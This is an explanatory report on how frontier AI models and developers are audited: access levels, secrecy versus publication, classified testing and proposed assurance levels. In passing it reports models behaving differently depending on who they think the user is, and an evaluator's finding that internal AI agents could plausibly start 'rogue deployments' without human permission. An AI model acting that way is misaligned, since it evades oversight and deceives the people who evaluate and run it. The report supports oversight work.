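# Confidential and public audits of frontier AI

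## What an audit can keep secret, and from whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a small number of companies, called developers, build them. A developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do, including what the models can do with the safeguards off, how staff decide that a model is ready for release, and how well the company guards its files. In an audit, an outside evaluator, such as a research group, a firm or a government office, examines a developer's models, practices or infrastructure against the developer's claims or against a standard. An audit often includes evaluations, which are tests of a model, but it can also cover things those tests would not reveal, such as how many people can copy the model.

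People in the field disagree about what counts as an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserved the term for rigorous examinations based on deep access to non-public information, and wrote that such auditing did not yet exist. The research group METR once issued a notice, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. "Evaluator" is therefore the safer word for the organisations that do most of this work.

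- METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, gives its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Donations fund METR, and several large developers have given it access to their models.
- Apollo Research, in Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, gives its mission as reducing catastrophic risk by auditing advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, with an initial focus on models that only appear to share their developers' aims.
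- Transluce is an independent nonprofit lab under the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Its researchers reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they take the user to be, according to Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that developers choose to share. In September 2026 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relayed reports that it would not get to test the two companies' new models.
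- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department. Until recently its name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

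### What evaluators examine, and how deeply

A single model is the simplest thing to audit, but Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to look at the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. For example, a developer may guard its public product well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can run it without the product's safeguards. Information security is therefore a subject for audit in its own right, and at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Safety practices are also a subject for audit, including who may approve a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff follow the written policy. Data centres matter too, because a large unannounced training run may add more to a company's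 risk than anything it sells. A company that cannot account for its own computing may have lost track of its activities or may be hiding some of them.

Access is what the evaluator may see, test and ask. The usual terms for it describe how much of a model's internals the evaluator can see.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its outputs. Sometimes these include the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A developer can make this access more revealing by supplying a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, since refusals hide what a model is able to do.

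Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator might receive log-probabilities, which show how likely a model rates each possible next piece of text, or some of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it works. This information makes measurements more precise, but it can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator can work out a model's size and design from log-probabilities.

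With white-box access, an evaluator can study all of a model's activations, compute how small changes to the weights would alter the output, and train the model further to uncover behaviour it doesn't normally show. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let an evaluator use some white-box tools without receiving a copy of the weights from the developer.

Access to company records is a separate category, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls "outside-the-box" access. It covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Records let an evaluator aim its tests at likely weak points. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks they do little good without someone to explain them. He said an auditor with a million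 documents gets no further than one with none, and needs "access to people, primarily". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went some way towards this by proposing to embed outside evaluators in the company.

The time available limits all of these. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments in their own scheme take more than 20 working days.

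Developers have a reason to limit auditors' access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditor who can see more of a system comes closer to being able to rebuild it from scratch, leaving aside the cost of computing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, therefore recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary".

### Access is not disclosure

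Disclosure is what people other than the evaluator and the developer later learn. In practice, it can be high or low regardless of how much the evaluator learns.

CAISSI has had some of the deepest access of any outside body. By May 5, 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments. A month later, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the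 centre was still not publishing its research, ABC News reported. On October 28 the company Scale released DualChem, a test of models' risks in chemistry and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a benchmark is a set of questions, and releasing it does not disclose what CAISSI found in the models it tested privately.

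At the other extreme, scorecards such as AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grade developers on public evidence alone. A patient reader can find the same evidence and retrace every grade.

Auditors with deep access can also publish a good deal of what they find. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It publicly concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Other audits involve little access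 and little publication. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and the system cards that developers publish alongside new models sometimes leave out the evaluators' names.

### What can be withheld

Even the fact that an audit took place can be kept secret. In its 2026 pilot, METR let each company leave without public disclosure that it had taken part, at any point before the company had approved any non-public information for the report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff to be careful with the names of calendar events, which appear on displays outside meeting rooms. It also warns them against confirming that METR does not have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what METR does have access to.

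The scope of an audit can also be kept secret, which may do more damage than it seems to. A developer maintains many models at once, including research versions and previews for partners. A favourable finding about the flagship product can be true, but readers who do not know that the evaluator examined nothing else will take it as a verdict on the whole company. The contract between evaluator and developer would often show what the audit covered, but Brundage and colleagues report that regulators and the public rarely see its terms.

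Secrecy about methods is harder to judge, because there can be good reasons for it. A developer that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them. This is a better reason to hide the questions than to hide the rules of the test. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

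An auditor can also publish its conclusions while some of the evidence stays private. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automated AI research in its February 2026 risk report, and publicly judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Some of the material behind METR's assessment was not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review, some results of internal monitoring and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In CAISSI's case, the conclusions stay private too.

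Any of these items may reach one audience and not another. The developer's board and executives usually read the results first. Brundage and colleagues would give them, and in some cases regulators, the full report, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted version. A government may learn the results as a regulator, as a customer or, like the US government, as the evaluator. Vetted experts can also see results that aren't made public. CAISI, for example, collects comments from a task force of national security specialists from across the government. A company usually has the most commercial reason to keep results from rival developers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry know-how between them. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed the safety of the other's systems. Publishing a detail for the customers,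 insurers and investors who might act on an audit also reveals it to every rival and attacker.

### Three positions and the question between them

People who agree that outsiders should examine AI developers disagree about how much of an audit should be public. Some favour confidential audits, others favour private access with published conclusions, and others want the evidence itself published.

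| Position | What the evaluator sees | Who learns the result | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | Non-public material, possibly including models without safeguards | The developer and, at most, a government | The developer, and a government that has similar access |
| Structured-access audit: private access, published conclusions | Non-public material under controlled conditions | Everyone, after redaction | Anyone can check the published reasoning; only people with similar access can check the withheld facts |
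| Public audit: published evidence | Public material, or private material that the developer agrees to release | Everyone | Anyone with the skill and resources to repeat the work |

Brundage and colleagues, in the middle row, also sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence the audits justify. But the rows differ on a simpler question, which is whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. This question comes from Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong.

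Suppose an evaluator inspects a developer's security and reports that 400 employees can copy the model weights. Readers cannot confirm the number and must trust the evaluator not to lie, but they can decide for themselves whether 400 is too many. If the evaluator writes only that access to the weights is adequately controlled, readers must also trust its judgement, because they do not know what it counted or what it would have called inadequate. Buck gives "based on private facts, things look ok" as an example of such a conclusion.

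The facts an audit leaves unstated may belong to the company or to the evaluators. In Buck's classification, METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk relies on the company's secrets, while the dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK institute rely on the evaluators' secrets. The US centre's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek relies on neither. Buck classifies METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as almost fully open, with a slight reliance on private facts because METR did not always attribute findings to a particular company. By this measure, a structured-access audit can be nearly as open as a public one. Reliance on private facts is best judged separately for each conclusion, since a single report may state its facts in one chapter and withhold them in the next.

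Any of the three arrangements has to pass four tests. Neither the access nor the publication should give dangerous knowledge, trade secrets or model weights to people who would misuse them. The evaluator should stay independent of whoever pays it, gives it access or controls it. Someone other than the evaluator should be able to verify the conclusion. And the people who rely on the conclusion should have good reason to trust it, which they may lack even when it can be verified. AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor grade for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Anyone could see how the graders had reached that grade, but some people at Google DeepMind said it made the scorecard less credible. Buck observes that a company can easily dismiss a grade that assumes the worst about whatever the company has not disclosed, especially when talking to its own employees, who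 know more of the private facts than the graders do.

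## The case for keeping audits confidential

A company can more easily dismiss a scorecard built on public evidence than the findings of an evaluator who has seen its private information. People who favour confidential audits argue that staff will speak more openly to such an evaluator if their admissions will stay private. They also argue that some tests require information that is itself secret, and that publishing a weakness helps attackers until someone fixes it.

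OpenAI described an example in September 2025. Testers at CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. They told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, before the public heard about them. Few people would want such flaws published before they are fixed. But many weaknesses in AI models take longer to fix. A developer can't remove a model's knowledge of virology in a day, and people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

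Most people who make this case apply it only to tests of weapons-related and cyber abilities. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine cases from high-risk industries, including aviation and nuclear plant cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to take more control of audits where the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. The researchers therefore want governments to take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially grey-box and white-box tests, because government staff can hold security clearances and have a legal mandate. They would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. The study found a correlation in a small number of cases and did not measure whether the audits worked. It also did not cover what happens after an audit, including publication, so it supports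 government involvement more than secrecy.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. A week later the press reported the halt to CAISI's public reports. Gizmodo, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, named Sean Cairncross, who has since left his post as National Cyber Director (Otto, 2026), among the officials who ordered it. Senator Ted Budd criticised the halt but accepted much of the security argument. In a letter, he asked for CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible", but agreed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had a critical role and that adversaries might steal American technology (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

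### How a classified evaluation works

The need for secret knowledge is clearest for nuclear weapons, because of an unusual American law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until the government declassifies it. Only people with the right clearance may see it. Most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

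To test whether a model can help build a nuclear bomb, an evaluator needs the correct answers, and many of them are Restricted Data. A company without cleared staff cannot write the answer key. It also cannot ask a weapons scientist to check the model's work, because confirming a correct answer would reveal a secret. The model's output might itself count as Restricted Data if it were correct, because the legal definition depends on what the information is about. No comparable law covers biology or hacking, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in journals and on websites. In those fields, a government can choose how much of a test to classify.

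The best-documented example is the work between the developer Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. Anthropic has described most of the steps.

1. Government specialists wrote the questions. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models, which means that they tried to get dangerous help out of them.
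2. The models ran in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as an effort to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.
3. The NNSA turned what it had learned into something less secret. It drew up a list of indicators that separate conversations about building weapons from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
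4. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, much as a spam filter sorts email.
5. Anthropic wrote artificial test conversations based on examples from the NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

The NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic did not want to show the NNSA its customers' conversations. Using artificial conversations avoided both problems. Anthropic received a list of warning signs and a check on its filter.

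Executive Order 14409 applies a similar idea to hacking, but it is less clear what the developer gets back. *Noteworthy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reproduces the order with staff comments. The Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, are to build a classified benchmark together. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government will share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean a detailed list of weaknesses or only notice that a model is capable enough to be covered.

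James Sanders, one of the commenters, called the classified process unusual. Sanders wrote that evaluators often hide their test questions but routinely publish methods and results, even for cyber risks.

### What the nuclear work achieved

In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the conversations about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

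These figures look better than they are. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful conversations, raised no false alarms and was wrong 3.8% of the time overall, then about 73% of the test conversations must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used more than 300 prompts, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is statistically compatible with a real false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Nearly all real conversations with Claude are harmless, so even at a rate well below 4%, false alarms would far outnumber the real cases.

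Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not give error rates for real traffic.

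The work still counts in favour of confidentiality. A private company got a usable defence from knowledge it could not legally see, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But the test mostly measured how well the classifier had learned the NNSA's list. People with clearances would have to judge whether that list covers what a weapons builder would ask. Anthropic's account also leaves out how much the Claude models helped the NNSA's red team, which is the result many outsiders would most want.

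### What governments publish after testing

The US government has tried to organise this kind of expertise across agencies. In November 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Members develop tests, assess risks together and red team models in fields from radiological security to conventional military capabilities. One of the ten laboratories, PNNL (2024), welcomed the chance to evaluate models before their release. None of the publications that NIST lists for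 CAISI is presented as the taskforce's findings, so outsiders have little besides its membership to judge it by.

The British and American institutes used to publish more detail about their tests. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five leading models under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers could learn what such models could do but not who had made each one. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published results for biology, cyber and software skills that identified the models by name.

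Nearly all of CAISI's recent assessments of individual models are about Chinese ones. It has published reports on DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI released several of these reports, along with guidance on how to test models, after June 2026, so the halt that the press reported has been partial.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are detailed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and covers the model's abilities, resistance to attack and compliance with harmful requests. CAISI described the computers, settings and scoring it used, and gave margins of error. It withheld some of the test material, including 30 malicious requests about hacking and a set of sensitive biology questions. For the biology questions, it reported whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but did not assess whether the answers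 were accurate. This limit is reasonable because a public answer key would help someone trying to make a weapon.

The same report contains scores for American models. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI gave these results:

| Model | Developer | Score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 21.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | 38.1% |
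| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 40.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | 57.2% |

CAISI ran the three American models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. It published their scores about a month after the reported halt.

Later in July, the two institutes were less specific. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it does not name, averaged 28.5. It also reports that four closed models already on the market had completed the whole attack, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts.

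Security explains some of the difference between CAISI's reports on Chinese and American models. Z.ai publishes its model weights, so CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and tested it on servers it controlled. It did not need Z.ai's cooperation, and any attacker could run the same tests. CAISI's deepest access to American models depends on voluntary agreements with their developers. Its findings about an unreleased model without safeguards may be new to everyone, including attackers.

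But security can't explain all of it. CAISI reported publicly that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking and that it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. A criminal choosing a tool would find this more useful than a score for a model protected by a company's filters, and Z.ai can't recall the weights. The usual justification for publishing is that honest users need the warning too. Budd defended the reports on Chinese models this way, saying they help businesses avoid unsafe models. The same argument applies to American models, and CAISI had already shown that it could publish their scores without the test questions.

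National competition fits the pattern at least as well. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates". That evaluation also covered cost and adoption, which have little to do with danger. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) scored how often the model's answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Contracts with American developers may also limit what CAISI can say, and some critics worry about political pressure on the centre. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

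### Candour and aviation safety reports

The claim that people are more honest in private is intuitive but hard to test, because nobody knows what the same people would have said under other rules. Some of the best evidence comes from aviation.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. The United pilots reported this through their airline's internal safety programme, and United warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

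The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national reporting scheme in 1975 and offered limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA staff remove names before sharing a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless there has been an accident or a crime, and it generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

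Pilots file some of those reports because of the waiver, which gives anyone who has broken a rule a selfish reason to file. But the FAA's own scheme had also offered immunity, and pilots still distrusted it, so who received the information seems to have mattered a lot.

Aviation supports part of the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. An engineer may well tell an outside evaluator more if their manager will never find out who talked. But NASA keeps only the names secret. It publishes the reports in a searchable public database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. United's pilots also reported honestly to their airline's programme, but United kept their report within the company, so it did not make other airlines' passengers safer. An AI evaluator who followed NASA's example would protect the identities of the people interviewed and publish what they revealed about the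 company's practices.

Developers might reply that companies also need protection, since a bad finding can lead to lawsuits or a fall in the share price. The closest evidence is METR's 2026 pilot, in which four developers gave deep access even though they expected a public report. The right to leave unnoticed and the partial anonymity of the findings were evidently enough protection for them. But outsiders can't tell whether other companies left, since any could do so in secret, or whether the four would have revealed more in a fully confidential audit.

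### Who can check a secret audit

The main objection to confidential audits is that outsiders can't tell a good one from a bad one. Suppose one team spends six months attacking a model with expert help, another asks it a few easy questions, and neither finds anything alarming. If both audits stay secret, the public sees the same thing in each case, at most a statement that testing took place. A developer that wants a reputation for safety then gains nothing by choosing the tougher team. The people who run a weak test may not discover their mistake either, because outside experts can't point it out.

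The problem gets worse when the standard is secret as well, because even a published pass or fail would then mean little. Sanders noted that a classified process gives the government more freedom to decide which models count as dangerous, and that everyone else then has to trust it to decide properly. The White House has also withheld its separate framework for voluntary testing. The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little of the framework.

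Defenders of classified testing reply that officials can check it on the public's behalf, as they already do with intelligence agencies in a democracy. Members of Congress can receive classified information, their aides can get clearances, and inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, can demand secret files.

There is good evidence that confidential audits can work. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors and omissions. The inspector general's staff then checked a sample of other wiretap applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 whose supporting files they reviewed. No outsider could have done this, because the applications were classified. But the inspectors had a written rule to check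 against, which required the FBI to keep a document supporting each factual claim, and they published their conclusions. The problems had also gone on for years before anyone looked. An inspector general could examine the NSA's benchmark in the same way if the NSA wrote down what a proper test involves and kept the records.

Oversight of AI testing has had a weaker start. When Senator Budd wrote to the White House in June about the halt to CAISI's reports, he cited the *Wall Street Journal*, so he appears to have learned of the halt from a newspaper, though other members of Congress may have had classified briefings. ABC News reported in November that the White House had not answered its specific questions about the centre, which by then had no permanent leader. Oversight would also be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds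 of employees to audit advanced AI, and the people who check that body's secret work would need enough technical skill to recognise a bad test.

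## The case for private access with published conclusions

If an audit stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough. Publishing the conclusions would let them see what the auditor examined and decided, while the most sensitive evidence stays private. Brundage and colleagues made the fullest case for this arrangement. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain access if developers took the advice.

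The argument for private access starts with how little outsiders can learn from a developer's public documents. A company may report that a model did badly on a hacking test, but readers rarely learn the exact test conditions, whether the result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or left out worse results. Proponents of private access expect this to get worse, because companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use and may publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping people break them.

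Companies could publish more than they do, but the authors think many of the missing details should stay private, and that most readers would need an expert to interpret them anyway. Other industries have faced the same problem. Accountants read a company's private records, and security firms break into its networks at its request. Before a merger, a "clean team" may study the other company's secrets, provided its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The authors want private auditors to do most of this work for AI, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

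These precedents show that companies can let outsiders see their secrets and stay in business, but they are weaker evidence that the outsiders' conclusions will be right.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A published conclusion is only useful if readers know how much checking went into it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to give an AI Assurance Level, or AAL, from 1 to 4. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so a company could in principle receive a high level even if the auditor found its safeguards terrible.

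AAL-1, or limited assurance, mainly concerns one AI system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, switch off its safety filters, and read its chain of thought and the raw scores behind its choice of words. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards and lets the auditor interview a few key staff. The auditor has to trust the company about almost everything else, including how it trained the model. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't rule out abilities that only skilled testers would uncover, models that the company hasn't mentioned, or deliberate concealment. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits.

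At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training logs, records of past incidents and model release decisions, and interviews with staff from several departments. It reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results, and staff who don't follow the written policy. But the auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

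AAL-3, high assurance, removes most of the need for that trust. The auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model, and may examine any system or decision. The auditor also checks what the company's computers have been doing, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. The audit can rule out most concealment if the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company that tampered with the equipment, or bought chips that someone else had tampered with, might still fool the auditors.

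AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. It is meant for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and use records from the chips to confirm what the company had run on them. The aim is to catch even fairly small hidden training runs. The remaining risks are a completely new method of evasion and an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

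The authors gave rough estimates of cost and readiness in January 2026:

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
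| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if large investments began soon |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

Both recommended levels depend on the developer being basically honest. A clean report at AAL-2 should reassure someone who worries that a developer is careless or rushed, but it should be much less reassuring to someone who thinks the developer would lie. Cost is a weak excuse for stopping at AAL-1, since a million dollars is little compared with what a frontier developer spends training a model.

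### Who reads which version

Under the proposal, the company's leaders and some regulators would get the full report, other employees and relevant government bodies would get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary. The summary would follow a standard format and cover the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to remove, an arbitrator could decide, or a standards body once one exists.

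The full report would also explain the auditor's reasoning and list what the auditor did not examine, including anything the company refused to show. If the company had no good reason for a refusal, the auditor should count it against the company. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps.

The public version is much less detailed and can leave out the facts behind the conclusions, so readers may have to trust the auditor's judgement. METR already publishes more than this. The proposal would also let the company write and publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, but even a fair summary can put the good news first. Letting the company write the summary also fits poorly with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories that calls for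 evaluators to keep full editorial control.

Most published conclusions are also likely to be favourable. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, which may fix problems before the results come out. The fixes make people safer, but a report that only describes the company after the fixes would hide how serious the problems were when the auditor arrived.

### The comparison with financial audit

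Financial auditing is the closest model for private access with published conclusions. A listed company prepares its accounts under detailed written rules that define, for example, when a sale counts as income. An auditor checks the company's records and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules. Investors never see the records, but they know what the opinion means because the rules are public. Brundage and colleagues borrow several ideas from financial auditing, including grades of assurance and a sharp distinction between error and fraud.

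There are no comparable rules for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Experts haven't agreed on how to measure the risk, what evidence would show that it is low, or how low is low enough. Frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. Existing laws mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy, and many leave its contents largely to the company. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call the practices for evaluating AI systems "strikingly thin", because organisations often rely on fixed sets of questions, in-house demonstrations and short tests.

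How much this matters depends on the kind of conclusion. In one of the sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues offer, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a check that a model must pass before the company releases it. An auditor with the right records can tell whether the company carried out the check, even without an agreed theory of AI risk. In another sample, the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models "is currently low". Two competent auditors could read the same files and disagree about this, because nobody has defined "low".

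The comparison therefore works well when an auditor checks a company's factual claims, and poorly when the auditor judges risk. Checking a company against its own policy falls somewhere in between. The auditor can determine whether staff followed the policy, but a company could get a clean report by following a weak policy.

Defenders of the comparison could reply that accounting is less settled than it looks. Auditors have to judge how many of a bank's borrowers will default and whether a struggling company is likely to survive the next year. They also began work without waiting for perfect standards. The rules took decades to develop, and scandals prompted many of them.

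This is a good reason to start auditing AI companies now, but it does not make verdicts on catastrophic risk as reliable as verdicts on accounts. Companies go bankrupt every year, so accountants regularly find out which of their forecasts were wrong. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control. An auditor could call the risk low five years in a row, be badly wrong each time, and not find out. Smaller incidents offer some feedback, although it is unclear how much they reveal about the worst cases.

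Settled rules don't guarantee good audits either. The auditors of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, had rules and access, but both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues partly blame auditors' dependence on a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. The gap could be wider in AI, because an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit is not designed to catch a company that lies.

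### How much access an auditor needs

The Assurance Levels describe whole audits, including the staff and records involved. Charnock and colleagues propose a narrower scale for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. They designed it around the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not specify what that means in detail, but access may be appropriate because it follows best practice, matches the state of the art, or is more innovative still. The researchers matched an access level to each of these three grounds.

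- Access Level 1 (AL1) corresponds to best practice. Evaluators get black-box access, including versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests, along with basic information about its training and safeguards. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 corresponds to the state of the art. It adds some grey-box tools, such as log-probabilities and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
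- AL3 corresponds to more innovative access. Evaluators get white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal test reports. It might suit a very large jump in capability where the decision to release the model depends on the results.

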